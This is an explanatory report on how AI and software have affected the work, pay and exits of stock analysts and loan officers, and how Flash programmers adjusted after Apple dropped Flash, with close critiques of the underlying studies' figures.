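An analyst who covered 2.4 more data-rich stocks than average was about 0.6 percentage points more likely to leave in any quarter, compared with a base rate of 3.9%. Over a year, that would raise the share of analysts who leave from about 15% to 17%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 1.1 percentage points. A simple comparison that ignores headlines gives an effect about half as large.

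| Group leaving | Exits per quarter, as a share of all analysts | Increase with 2.4 more data-rich stocks | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any analyst | 3.9% | 0.6 points | 15% |
| Most accurate 25% | 0.7% | 0.5 points | About 60% |
| "All-stars" | 0.1% | Close to zero | Close to zero |

Grennan and Michaely report two different base rates for the most accurate analysts, 0.7% in a table and 0.073% in the text. The table's figure is right, because the standard deviation reported with it, 8.5%, fits a base rate of 0.73%. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is the square root of p(1 − p), so a base rate of 0.073% would give only 2.7%. The text also gives the increase as 0.045 percentage points when it should be about 0.45. Because both figures in the text are ten times too small, the relative increase of about 60% is unaffected.

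Taken at face value, these figures mean that the most accurate quarter of analysts made up about four-fifths of the extra exits, compared with a fifth of exits normally. The four-fifths figure may be too high, because the outcome counts analysts who both left and had been accurate, and forecasts tend to be more accurate for large companies. Analysts who cover many data-rich stocks may therefore be more likely to count as accurate. If so, exits by accurate analysts would rise with exposure even if accurate and inaccurate analysts responded to data in the same way.

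*Institutional Investor* chooses its All-stars by surveying funds, so the award may reflect popularity with clients more than accuracy. Exposure had no clear effect on All-stars' exits. But an exit rate of 0.1% means only about 60 to 75 departures in seven years, too few to rule out a 50% increase in exits.

Good forecasters lost part of their advantage to software, while analysts who were popular with clients kept theirs, as Freund and Mann's model would predict.

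Analysts count as leaving when they disappear from the main database of brokerage forecasts. Grennan and Michaely call these exits "quits", but the database does not distinguish resignations from dismissals. Analysts who move to an investment fund and go on analysing the same companies also count as exits, so some exits are changes of employer rather than the end of a career in research.

### What the remaining analysts did

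Most analysts stayed. Grennan and Michaely report the changes in analysts' work in standard deviations, which the table below converts into ordinary units. The change in meetings is for an analyst covering 2.4 more data-rich stocks, and all other changes are for a stock with one standard deviation more posts.

| Outcome | Average | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting to cover a stock in a quarter | 28.1% | −1.9 points |
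| Chance of dropping a stock in a quarter | 4.8% | +0.4 points |
| Questions per analyst on an earnings call | 3.6 | +0.15 |
| Length of questions | 55 words | +1.5 words |
| Questions on an easily measured topic | 85% | −3 points |
| Questions on a topic that is hard to measure | 19% | +4 points |
| Meetings in a quarter | 11.5 | +2.6 |

Analysts moved away from data-rich stocks mainly by not starting to cover new ones. The evidence that they dropped stocks they already covered is weaker because it depends on the instrument. In the simple comparison, analysts were slightly less likely to drop a stock with many posts. They were more likely to do so only when Grennan and Michaely used headline length as the instrument. Grennan and Michaely describe the two sets of estimates as similar, but this is true only for starting coverage.

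The evidence that analysts ask harder questions is also weaker than it sounds. Grennan and Michaely measure complexity by counting words, and the increase is a word and a half. They class a topic as easily measured if it includes a word such as "sale" or "margin", and as hard to measure if it includes a word such as "brand" or "technology". The shift from easily measured to hard-to-measure topics fits the idea that analysts leave simple numbers to software, but the rise in hard-to-measure topics is statistically weak and shrinks by more than half in a comparison across different stocks.

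The increase in meetings comes from comparing different analysts, which weakens what would otherwise be the best evidence that analysts turned to tasks that need personal contact. When Grennan and Michaely followed the same analyst over time, the total number of meetings did not rise as more of the analyst's stocks became data-rich. Meetings with investors became more frequent, and meetings with company managers less so. The counts also miss private conversations, because they come from a database of public events such as conference presentations and investor days. The analysts seem to have spent more effort selling their research to clients but no more on gathering soft information from managers.

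As posts about a company increased, the same analyst's forecasts for it became more accurate, and so did the average forecast of all its analysts. But the gain came mostly from analysts with a record of accuracy, who were also leaving fastest. Forecasts were also less accurate for stocks with more posts when Grennan and Michaely compared the stocks that one analyst covered in the same year.

### New skills or existing ones

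To find out where analysts went after leaving, Grennan and Michaely looked up the LinkedIn profiles of a random sample of 398 from 2004 to 2016, which they describe as about 25 people a year.

| Next job | Share of leavers |
|---|---|
| Asset management | 19.6% |
| Another finance role, such as corporate finance | 16.1% |
| Research for an investment fund | 15.8% |
| Investor relations | 9.3% |
| Another role at the same employer | 9.3% |
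| Own business | 9.1% |
| Consulting | 7.0% |
| Corporate strategy | 5.3% |
| Financial technology company | 4.8% |
| Other | 3.8% |

About 35% went into asset management or fund research, where they could probably keep analysing companies. Over the period, that share fell and the share taking non-research jobs rose. Leavers who had covered more data-rich stocks were also less likely than others to take a research job and more likely to take a non-research one, although this result rests on only 209 people. Grennan and Michaely report 452 people in the comparison in their 2022 slides, but the estimates and the percentages for each destination are identical to the earlier ones, so the slides add little independent support.

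These moves seem to rely more on skills the analysts already had than on new ones. Investor relations staff explain a company's results to analysts and shareholders, and a former analyst already knows the industry, the accounts and many of the people. A job at a financial technology company would be more likely to require new technical skills, but few leavers took one, and exposure to data-rich stocks did not make such a move more likely. The study has no records of courses, degrees or training.

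Some learning probably happened on the job. Analysts told Grennan and Michaely that nearly every company now has a technology side, and that following it taught them about areas outside their specialism and opened the way to corporate jobs. They also said brokerages had begun to recruit people with backgrounds in technology or health care. So brokerages seem to have acquired some new skills by hiring different people rather than retraining their existing analysts.

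Lower pay may have pushed some analysts out. Grennan and Michaely had no pay data, but an analyst's pay depends partly on how much trading the research generates. When an analyst upgraded or downgraded a stock with one standard deviation more posts, the share price moved 0.24 percentage points less than usual by the next day, and trading rose by less. This evidence is indirect and does not use the headline instrument. Investors may simply care less about any one opinion when a company is already discussed constantly.

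### When the employer has the AI

The AI discussed so far belonged to investors or outside suppliers and competed with analysts. An employer can also buy AI for its own analysts, and the relationship with exits is then reversed. In Grennan and Michaely's data, analysts, including the most accurate ones, were less likely to leave a brokerage that had acquired an AI company. The 2022 slides show the same pattern for a broader measure that includes purchases of data.

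One explanation is that AI inside the brokerage helps analysts with their work, while AI outside it makes their work less valuable. But brokerages made only 18 acquisitions of AI companies in the period, and Grennan and Michaely have no instrumental variable for them. A brokerage that can afford to buy an AI company may also be growing and paying well, which would keep analysts there even if the AI didn't help them.

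Studies of forecast accuracy support the first explanation. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2021), Cao, Jiang and colleagues built an AI model to compete with analysts. They compared the two before and after new databases of alternative data became available for some companies (*From man versus machine to man plus machine*, IR Impact, 2023). Alternative data comes from outside a company's accounts, such as satellite images of its car parks. Analysts who covered those companies improved relative to the model after the data became available. Most of the gain was at brokerages that had been hiring people with AI skills, and analysts with AI could still beat a model that had no human input.

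*AI-powered Analysts* also reports more accurate forecasts at brokerages that use AI more, partly because AI reduces the effects of tiredness and excessive optimism. The benefit was greater for analysts with less experience of the company they were forecasting. If AI lets a newcomer forecast almost as well as someone who has followed a company for ten years, the experienced analyst's skill is worth less to an employer, even though both forecast better.

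Both studies measure how well analysts forecast, not how many of them keep their jobs, so neither shows whether brokerages will need as many.

### Richer reports, less accurate forecasts

Generative AI lets analysts collect far more information, but someone still has to check it and turn it into one forecast. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) studies what happened after the data supplier FactSet launched an AI platform called Mercury in December 2023, at no extra cost to existing subscribers. Mercury uses FactSet's databases to answer questions in plain English, draws charts and helps assemble presentations, so it does some of the explaining that Grennan and Michaely had considered beyond AI.

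Xue and colleagues used a language model to count the sources, topics and analytical methods in research reports by 413 analyst teams from 2022 to 2024. They then used difference-in-differences to compare reports that cited FactSet with reports that did not. After the launch, the FactSet reports had 26% more sources, 24% more topics and 21% more methods. They were also more likely to come out within three days of an earnings announcement.

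Yet their forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to other analysts' recent forecasts for the same company, according to the September 2026 version of the paper. Their reports also generated less trading, a drop equal to 21% of the average. This drop resembles the weaker market reactions in Grennan and Michaely's data and is bad for analysts whose pay depends on trading.

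Accuracy fell mainly among analysts with the most to process, such as those who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for two or more companies on the same day. Among analysts with lighter loads, the decline was mostly too small to distinguish from zero. The richer reports also contained more conflicting signals about future earnings, and reports with more of these conflicts had less accurate forecasts.

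Xue and colleagues then checked whether the information had become worse. They trained a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the signals in the reports together with company accounts and other analysts' recent forecasts. It was slightly more accurate than the analysts on average, and its accuracy on the FactSet reports did not fall significantly after the launch. This suggests that the information was still good and that overloaded analysts could not make full use of it.

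Xue and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their test. They split the data into training and test sets at random, so the algorithm could learn from later years and then predict earlier ones, which no analyst can do. Its measured advantage over analysts may therefore be too large. Even so, the result could encourage a brokerage to leave the final forecast to software, at least when its analysts are busy. The software would still depend on analysts, since its inputs included their reports and forecasts.

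The main comparison also has a weakness, because Xue and colleagues know which reports cited FactSet but not who used Mercury, and analysts choose their own sources. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50% after the launch. If analysts turned to it especially when a company was hard to forecast, accuracy would have fallen even if AI had no effect. The same comparison for reports that cited other data suppliers showed no similar changes, so an industry-wide trend is unlikely to explain the result.

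Other research has found that generative AI makes analysts more accurate. Xue and colleagues point to a study of Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT, and argue that a general chatbot mostly saves time on routine tasks, whereas Mercury gives analysts more to read. This would also explain the difference from *AI-powered Analysts*, where AI reduced the effects of tiredness. On this account, AI helps analysts when it reduces their work, but they can do worse when it gives them more information to check. In a survey that Xue and colleagues cite, only 9% of analysts said that AI improved their forecasts, while 55% worried about its accuracy or bias.

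### Labour's share in investment management

Even if analysts keep their jobs, a larger part of the income from their work may go to whoever owns the data. Abis and Veldkamp (2022), in *The Changing Economics of Knowledge Production*, estimated how large this shift could be at investment management firms, which produce forecasts for their own portfolios. They describe two ways of turning data into knowledge:

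- Old methods, such as traditional statistics: K = A × D^γ × L^(1−γ)
- AI methods, such as machine learning: K = A × D^α × L^(1−α)

K is the value of the knowledge produced, D is the firm's stock of usable data, L is the number of analysts who use the method, and A is the method's productivity. The exponents γ, for the old methods, and α, for AI, show how much output depends on data. If firms compete for analysts, each will hire until the last analyst hired adds just enough output to cover the wage. The analysts' total pay is then a share 1 − γ of output under the old methods and 1 − α under AI. The rest goes to the owners of the data.

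Abis and Veldkamp estimate that the exponent on data in the production function is 0.816 with the old methods (γ) and 0.867 with AI (α). At these values, doubling the data without hiring anyone would raise output by 76% with the old methods and 82% with AI. Doubling the number of analysts without adding data would raise it by only 14% and 10%, respectively.

Suppose a firm produces knowledge worth $100 million a year. With the old methods, its analysts receive $18.4 million and the owners of the data $81.6 million. With AI, the analysts would receive $13.3 million of the same output. Their share would fall by 5.1 percentage points, a drop of more than a quarter. For their pay to stay at $18.4 million, output would have to grow by 38%, to about $138 million. The published article, Abis and Veldkamp (2024), gives the fall as 5%, which is easy to misread as a cut of one-twentieth in analysts'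 pay.

Firms do not publish how much data they hold, so Abis and Veldkamp inferred it. They sorted 308,600 job advertisements from 2010 to 2018 by the words in them. An advertisement that mentioned machine learning more often than statistics, for example, counted as one for an AI analyst. They estimated how much data each firm held from the number of data managers it hired to collect, clean and store data. They took wages from a salary website.

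The result depends heavily on how quickly data loses its value. Abis and Veldkamp's main estimate assumes 3% a month, and they consider 1% to 3% the most realistic range.

| Value lost each month | Analysts' share, old methods | Analysts' share, AI | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.0% | 8.4% | About 23 points |
| 3% | 18.4% | 13.3% | 5.1 points |
| 10% | 36.0% | 31.0% | About 5 points |

The analysts' share falls in every row, but the size of the fall is uncertain, and the main estimate is near the bottom of the range. Abis and Veldkamp compare a fall of 5 points with the Industrial Revolution, when, by their reading of historians' estimates, the share of income going to owners of capital rose by 5 to 20 points.

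Labour here also includes only analysts. The average firm in the data had about 54 data managers, compared with 32 traditional analysts and two AI analysts. The model treats data managers' wages as an investment that data owners make out of their own share. Some of the income that analysts lose may therefore go to other workers, in which case labour's total share would fall by less than the table shows.

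The number of analyst jobs grew despite the smaller share. Between 2015 and 2018, the estimated number of AI analysts rose from 350 to 4,537, or about one analyst in seven, and they earned on average $26,333 a year more than traditional analysts. But traditional analysts accounted for about 65% of the growth in analyst jobs. Abis and Veldkamp think that traditional analysts also became more productive because they had more data. These estimates come from job advertisements rather than payrolls, and part of the growth comes from firms that entered the data after 2015. They also do not show whether the new AI analysts had retrained or came from outside the industry.

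Demand for analysts therefore seems to have grown at investment firms in the same years that data-rich stocks were driving analysts out of brokerages. About a third of the leavers in Grennan and Michaely's sample moved to investment firms, but the analysts with the most data-rich stocks were the least likely to do so.

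## Loan officers and statistical credit scoring

Loan officers evaluate credit applications and approve them or recommend a decision. In the United States they typically need a bachelor's degree and on-the-job training. Most American lenders also use software that recommends a decision, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational guide *Loan Officers*. Much of this software uses credit scoring, which estimates statistically whether a borrower will repay. A loan officer's own employer installs the scoring model, whereas stock analysts mostly faced competition from software outside their firms.

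### Four parts of a lending decision

An officer gathers facts about the applicant, weighs them, judges what the file leaves out and tries to win the customer.

| Part of the decision | The officer's work | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Collect income, accounts and credit history | Retrieve electronic records; staff still visit businesses and check documents |
| Weighing them | Estimate the risk, then set the amount and interest rate | All of it for simple consumer loans |
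| Judging the applicant | Interview, telephone, look at the premises | Analyse some text and images; people still hold the conversation |
| Winning the customer | Find borrowers, explain loans, compete with other lenders | Take applications online; staff still guide applicants |

Weighing an applicant's financial record uses hard information, such as debts and past repayments, which anyone can record and process. Judging the applicant depends on soft information, such as how convincingly a shop owner explains a bad month. A lender could ask officers to score their conversations with applicants and feed the scores into a model, but someone would still have to hold the conversations, and two officers might score the same one differently.

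Scoring therefore affects the assessment of creditworthiness far more than the other parts of a loan officer's job. This should help officers who also interview and sell, but it offers less protection to loan underwriters, who specialise in that assessment.

### Separating hard from soft information

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied a Chinese company that made small unsecured loans to businesses from 2011 to 2015. Its loan officers did little except evaluate information and make lending decisions. Field staff visited each business and collected its accounts, then a computer assigned the application at random to an officer at headquarters. The officer could look at photographs of the premises and telephone the borrower, which officers did in about half of cases. Every borrower paid 24% to 25% interest a year, so for approved applicants the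 main decision was how much to lend.

To divide these decisions in two, Liu trained a separate machine-learning model for each of 28 officers. It predicted that officer's loan sizes from the 70 recorded facts in each file. The prediction represents the officer's use of hard information, and the remainder represents soft information:

Soft part = actual loan size − loan size predicted from hard information

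If the model predicts a loan of 50,000 yuan from the borrower's file and the officer lends 60,000, the soft part is +10,000. Some of that difference could reflect the officer's mood. But loans that were larger than predicted were more profitable, so the soft part contains some real information about borrowers.

Liu then trained another model on past repayments and used it to redistribute each month's loans. The borrower the model rated safest received the largest loan, the next safest the second largest, and so on, but no borrower received more than they had requested. The table shows the profit on 6,776 loans that Liu had kept out of the training data.

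| How the loan sizes were set | Profit as a share of the amount lent |
|---|---|
| Officers, hard information only (estimated) | 14.0% |
| Officers, hard and soft information (actual) | 15.6% |
| Linear regression (simulated) | 13.5% |
| Machine learning with decision trees (simulated) | 21.5% |

When both used only hard information, machine learning beat the officers by 7.5 percentage points. The officers' soft information narrowed the gap by only 1.6 points. The 38% gain that Liu reports compares machine learning's 21.5% with the officers' actual 15.6%. The 1.6 points are a minimum because the method can count soft information as a response to hard information. If an officer always telephones after seeing a fall in sales, for example, part of what the officer learns from the call is counted as a reaction to the fall itself.

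The linear regression, which gives each fact a fixed weight and adds them up, did worse than the officers. This may help explain an earlier result in the officers' favour. *Why Hire Loan Officers?* (Wang, 2014) compared officers at a large Chinese lender with an algorithm that used only hard information. The officers, who could also see credit scores, earned the lender about $35 more per loan, roughly three times what it paid them. Wang doubted that a better algorithm would beat them, because this one already had the advantage of being fitted to the same repayments it was tested on. But that advantage only helps an algorithm find patterns it can represent, and in Liu's data whether the officers won depended on the model.

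The officers used between 25 and 56 of the 205 variables in the files (counting each category of answer separately), while 147 were useful to the machine-learning model. They also overreacted to alarming figures, such as very low cash flow, and lent those borrowers too little. Experience did not correct this. But the same figures also led officers to find out more, and the part of their decisions based on soft information then predicted repayment better.

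Software may be able to reproduce some of this skill. When Liu trained a model only on loans handled by the officers who were best at gathering soft information, it made better decisions than either people or the original model, probably because some recorded facts correlate with what those officers learned by telephone.

No borrower received a loan sized by the model, so the 21.5% is an estimate, but the rankings can be checked against actual repayments. Loans in the model's bottom tenth lost 16% of the amount lent, and those in its top tenth earned 28%. When Liu ranked borrowers by how generously officers had treated them, loans to the bottom tenth earned 15% and loans to the top tenth earned 17%. The test also covers only approved borrowers, which is a larger gap in the evidence. The lender turned down more than half of its applicants, and the model might have been better or worse than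 officers at choosing whom to refuse.

### Underwriters against software in car loans

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) makes a more direct comparison, because it studies a large American car lender that ran both systems at once. In 2013 the lender introduced software that could decide applications without a person. The lender randomly assigned each application to the software or a human underwriter, with equal odds. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

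In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues reported a 26.4% profit on loans underwritten by humans. Automated loans earned 2.7 percentage points more (a 10.2% improvement), and their default rate was 1.6 points lower (a 6.8% relative fall). Borrowers also paid 0.44 points more interest on the automated loans, so some of the extra profit probably came from higher interest rates rather than better prediction. Higher rates can also drive customers away, which average profit per loan does not capture.

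Underwriters did worst where they had an incentive to put winning customers ahead of assessing risk. Lenders compete for the dealerships' loans, and this lender required special approval and a higher interest rate if a high-risk buyer wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Just below that limit, underwriters could still offer an attractive rate, and they accepted riskier borrowers. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was 8 percentage points (38%) lower for the software than for the underwriters. Combining sales with risk assessment in one job can therefore give the employer a reason to take the assessment away from the worker, even though the combination may make the job look harder to automate.

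People and software performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The software's advantage was largest on complex loans, which Jansen and colleagues define as those whose defaults are hardest to predict. This contradicts the common expectation that people will keep the difficult cases. However, the borrowers applied through a dealership, so the underwriters probably had little chance to gather soft information. A lender might still automate the simple loans first, since doing so would save wages without losing accuracy.

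### When overruling the software pays

Loan officers made the lending decisions at a company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang until 2020, and software made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators' cap on interest rates then made it harder to charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults. The software rejected so many applicants that the company struggled to grow, so managers kept the software but hired new officers to make the final decisions.

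Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, examined 18,490 loans that these officers approved in 2024. The software used more than 20,000 variables to recommend an amount, interest rate and term. An officer then met the applicant online for about half an hour. On average, officers lent 27% more than the software recommended and charged 14.5% interest instead of the recommended 18.2%. For 61% of the loans, they had overruled a recommendation to refuse.

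On average, the officers' changes reduced profit by an estimated 0.5% of the amount lent. But the median change in profit was close to zero and 52% of the changes raised profit, so large losses on a minority of the changes pulled the average down. Chen and colleagues read the officers' written comments and checked when and for whom the officers had approved each loan. The table converts some of the study's estimates into percentage points of the amount lent.

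| Circumstances of the loan | Difference in the officer's contribution to profit |
|---|---|
| Comments mention support from the borrower's family | +0.9 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit involving the borrower | +0.6 |
| Comments describe the borrower's suppliers or customers | +0.5 |
| Officer approved it in the last working hour on Friday | −0.6 |
| Officer had little experience of the borrower's industry | −0.7 |
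| Officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.7 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.1 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.4 |

Overruling the software helped most when the officer had learned something that was not in its data. For example, one officer noted that an applicant with a pending lawsuit was suing someone, not being sued. Family support and explanations of lawsuits added more profit when the software had advised refusal than when it had advised approval. Debts to other lenders, whose consequences are hard to work out, also did more harm when the software had advised refusal.

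Incentives mattered too. From July 2024 the company evaluated officers equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate on those loans. After the change, soft information added more to profit and shared origins did less damage, but tiredness became a bigger problem. *Making sense of soft information* (2018) finds that soft information also led to worse loans at an American-style credit union, a lender owned by its members, when officers were busy or a weekend was near.

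The average loss of 0.5% does not mean that the Zhejiang lender would earn more without officers. For loans that the software advised refusing, Chen and colleagues calculated what the lender would have earned at the software's suggested amount and interest rate. But a refused applicant would have borrowed nothing, and one offered that rate might not have accepted it. The comparison largely leaves out the extra lending, which may have been the officers' main contribution. It also excludes applicants whom officers refused.

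Lenders may also keep officers in case conditions change. Khoei (2026), in *When Models Fail*, proposes that human underwriters protect car lenders against shocks that are missing from a model's training data. If so, an officer who adds little in most years could still be worth employing.

### What happened to the occupation

American employers had 58% more loan officers in 2023 than in 2000, despite the spread of credit scoring. From surveys of employers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were 203,530 in 2000 (*2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*), 305,330 in November 2004 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, November 2004*) and 284,530 in May 2011 (the May 2011 edition). Its estimate for May 2023 was 321,090.

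Using a separate data series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that loan officer jobs will grow about 1%, from 334,100 in 2023 to 338,700 in 2033, compared with 4% for all occupations. The Bureau expects households and businesses to keep needing credit, but expects technology and bank branch closures to slow job growth.

Loan officer employment depends partly on the number of loans, which changes with interest rates. When rates fall, many homeowners replace their mortgages with cheaper ones, and each replacement needs processing. Much of this work disappears when rates rise. Employment figures alone are therefore not enough to tell whether software caused the fall between 2004 and 2011, or whether it replaced any loan officers during the growth before and after.

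Suppose 1,000 officers each process 100 loans a year, and new software raises that to 125. If the total stays at 100,000 loans, lenders need only 800 officers. If lower interest rates raise the total to 150,000 loans, they need 1,200, so employment grows by 20% despite the software. If higher rates cut the total to 60,000 loans, they need 480. The software alone would have cut 200 of the 520 jobs lost in that case, and the fall in lending would account for the other 320.

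Dividing the number of loans by the number of officers would only partly solve the problem. Lenders may keep spare staff through a slow year, so the ratio can fall even as software improves. Software can also cause part of the growth in loans by making credit cheaper or quicker to obtain.

The totals also combine different jobs, since the official category includes people who sell mortgages, underwriters who assess risk and staff who deal with missed payments. If a bank replaced 100 underwriters with software and hired 100 salespeople, the count would not change. Projections for related occupations hint at such a shift. For 2025 to 2035, O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry* lists slow growth for loan officers but a decline for loan interviewers and clerks, and for insurance underwriters, who also assess risk. But these forecasts cannot show that software has already replaced anyone.

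None of these studies tracks displaced loan officers into later jobs. Some officers may have moved into selling loans or relied more on personal contact, as stock analysts did when they met investors more often. Others may have left banking. The officers the Zhejiang lender hired in 2023 were not the ones who had made its decisions before 2021, so the new hiring doesn't show what happened to those who lost their jobs.

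## Flash programmers after Apple dropped the software

Nobody followed displaced loan officers into their next jobs, but *The Death of a Technical Skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2020; revised 2025) uses records from an online marketplace for freelancers to trace what happened to Adobe Flash work, and to the programmers who did it, when demand for the skill collapsed. Flash was a set of tools for making games, advertisements and applications that ran in a web browser. In April 2010 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, announced in an open letter that iPhones and iPads would not support it.

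Apple's business decision destroyed demand for Flash programmers, and no machine took over their tasks. Steve Jobs gave technical reasons for it, but many people in the industry thought Apple wanted control over what ran on its devices. Clients still needed interactive web pages and paid programmers to build them with other tools, mainly HTML5 and CSS3. The case is therefore evidence of how skilled workers switch when one of their skills loses its market, but not of whether software replaces them.

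Flash took months or years to learn, even for someone who already knew another programming language. Tambe told Knowledge at Wharton that technical skills are unusual because they often depend on one company's product, so they can lose their value suddenly.

### The marketplace and the survey

Employers on the marketplace labelled each job opening with up to ten skills, so Horton and Tambe could tell Flash jobs from other programming jobs. Official statistics group the two together. The site also logged paid hours with a time clock.

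The data cover about 324,000 workers, 1,871 of whom had earned money from Flash before the letter. Horton and Tambe compared 1,397 Flash programmers with 1,342 similar freelancers who had never used Flash on the site. They matched the two groups on time since joining, average pay, hours, earnings and number of applications. Before the letter, the Flash group had worked 829 hours on average and the comparison group 821, and pay and hours had followed similar trends in both groups.

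Flash programmers who switched to other skills might have taken work from the comparison group, which would make the Flash programmers' losses look too small. But in more than 70% of openings, the applicants came from only one of the two groups.

Many of these programmers did not specialize in Flash. It made up a quarter of their hours on average, and half of them spent 13% or less of their time on it. These shares are probably too low, because some employers described the skills they wanted without labelling them. Horton and Tambe also estimated how the effects grew with the share of time spent on Flash, which gives an implied effect for someone who worked only with Flash.

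A 2017 survey drew responses from 186 former Flash developers, 43% of those invited. All were still active on the site, so the survey missed anyone who had stopped freelancing there.

### Fewer jobs at the same pay

Openings for Flash work fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2015. Yet each remaining opening attracted about as many applicants as before, and employers paid new hires about the same. Employers also filled a slightly smaller share of Flash openings than of openings for PHP, a popular programming language that Horton and Tambe used for comparison. If unemployed Flash programmers had been competing for the last jobs, employers should have found those jobs easier to fill.

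The number of people doing Flash work fell faster than the hours available, so those who continued went from about 40 hours of it a month to nearly 60. Soon after the letter, more people were leaving Flash than starting it, and departures peaked about five months later. Not everyone saw the change at the time, and in August 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* reported rising demand for Flash workers.

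Steady average pay could have hidden losses if only the best programmers remained, so Horton and Tambe tracked each programmer's pay across all their work on the site, including work that did not use Flash.

| Outcome compared with similar freelancers | Average Flash programmer | Implied for someone who did only Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | No change | No fall, possibly a rise |
| Hours in months with paid work | About 10% fewer | About 20% fewer |
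| Applications in months with any | No clear change | About 10% more |

If hourly pay stays the same and hours fall by 10%, income from the site also falls by about 10%. MIT IDE's *The Case for Technological Reskilling* (2020) contrasts the small wage losses of Flash programmers with earnings losses of 15% or more after mass layoffs, but the first figure is hourly pay and the second is total earnings. Measured by total earnings, a programmer who did only Flash may have lost as much as a worker in a mass layoff. The estimates for hours are imprecise, and some programmers may have found work elsewhere, but the gap showed no sign of closing within two years.

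The survey is also less reassuring than the pay records. About half of respondents said their hours of Flash work had fallen significantly, and about 30% said their Flash pay had.

### Looking for other work early

Horton and Tambe measured how closely each job application matched the programmer's past work. Suppose a programmer has done two projects, one using skills A and B and the other using B and C. Half of their experience is in B and a quarter each in A and C. An application for a job that needs only B scores 0.5, and one for a job that needs only D and E scores 0.

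Flash programmers' scores fell relative to the comparison group, and they fell furthest among those who had done the most Flash work. The decline became clear about eight months after Jobs's letter, when Flash openings were still fairly plentiful. Horton and Tambe link this timing to the announcement that Android phones would stop supporting Flash, but they date the announcement to late 2011, about a year after the decline became clear. Programmers had apparently begun to look beyond Flash before the announcement.

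### Why pay can hold while jobs disappear

When jobs disappear, pay normally falls because the same number of workers compete for less work. But pay need not fall if workers leave and newcomers stay away, so that the number of workers shrinks as fast as the number of jobs. The table shows an imaginary market that starts with 100 workers and 100 jobs. About a fifth of the workers leave each year for ordinary reasons, such as retirement.

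| Year | Jobs | Workers at the start | Ordinary departures | Newcomers | Switch to another skill | Workers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 80 |
| 2 | 50 | 80 | 16 | 0 | 14 | 50 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Four-fifths of the jobs disappear, but the number of workers falls too, so there is still one worker for each job and nobody has to accept lower pay to find work. Only 39 people switch. The rest of the decline comes from workers who leave as they normally would and aren't replaced by newcomers.

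People leave early because an hour's work earns them both wages and experience that raises their later pay. The published version of *The Death of a Technical Skill* describes this learning as a form of pay outside the wage, whose expected value suddenly fell.

Suppose a Flash programmer earns $20 an hour, and each hour of experience adds $5 to future earnings. After Apple's letter, the wage is still $20, but another hour of Flash experience adds nothing to future earnings. If a beginner's job in another technology pays $17 an hour and each hour of experience adds $5 to future earnings, the job is worth $22 an hour, and the programmer should take it. For someone close to retirement, an hour of experience in the new technology might be worth only $1. The new job is then worth $18, so it makes sense to stay with Flash.

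Horton and Tambe formalise this with workers who each have a two-period career. An experienced worker produces 1 unit and a beginner produces y, which is less than 1. The pay per unit is w_F in Flash and w_O in other work, and δ is the value today of a dollar earned in the second period. Everyone knows that Flash will be gone by then. A beginner can choose between:

- Flash now, then starting again elsewhere: y·w_F + δ·y·w_O
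- Other work from the start: y·w_O + δ·w_O

Beginners will choose Flash only if it pays at least as much over both periods, which requires

w_F / w_O = 1 + δ(1 − y)/y

or more. If a beginner is 60% as productive as an experienced worker and δ is 0.9, Flash must pay 60% more than other work to attract anyone new. Experienced workers have only one period left. They will stay as long as w_F is at least y·w_O, so they would accept a pay cut of up to 40% before starting again as beginners elsewhere.

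Pay can therefore end up anywhere from 40% below to 60% above its old level, depending on how far demand falls. With these numbers, beginners used to produce 37.5% of the output (0.6 out of 1.6). If demand falls by that much and no beginners enter, the experienced workers meet the remaining demand at the old rate of pay. Pay rises if demand falls by less than this and drops if it falls by more. Horton and Tambe write that pay reaches its minimum as soon as beginners stop entering, but their diagram shows it falling gradually, as their equations imply.

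So pay can fall even in this model. If demand had fallen by 80% in a single period, pay would have dropped by the full 40%. Flash programmers had several years to adjust, and Jobs warned them in his letter at the start.

### Who could switch

Horton and Tambe estimated programmers' ages from the year they left education and divided them into three age groups. Pay and hours fell considerably in the oldest group compared with similar freelancers of the same age. In the youngest group, both may have risen slightly, although these programmers also had to send more applications.

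Younger and middle-aged programmers also began to ask for more money for Flash projects than for others, while older programmers asked for about the same for both. This fits the idea that people with longer careers ahead wanted extra pay for work that taught them nothing of lasting value. Horton and Tambe acknowledge that programmers' preferences for particular tools could also explain the difference.

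Older programmers lost pay even though the market rate for Flash did not fall. They also had to apply for unfamiliar jobs, and the estimate covers all their work, not just Flash. They had probably built more of their experience in Flash than younger programmers had, many of whom had not yet specialised, so they had more to lose when they moved.

A second skill also helped. The next table compares Flash programmers who listed certain skills on their profiles with those who did not.

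| Skills on the profile | Hourly pay after the letter | Hours after the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly Adobe products | No change | Fell |
| HTML5 | No clear change | Rose |
| C++ or Java | Rose | No clear change |

HTML5 was the most obvious skill for Flash programmers to move to because it did much of what Flash had done. About 20% of Flash job openings already mentioned it when Jobs published the letter, and more than 30% did by the end of the data. Some of these jobs may have involved converting old Flash pages to HTML5, which would have given people who knew both technologies an advantage. The evidence for C++ and Java is harder to interpret because programmers who knew those languages may have been better programmers in general, whose pay would have risen anyway.

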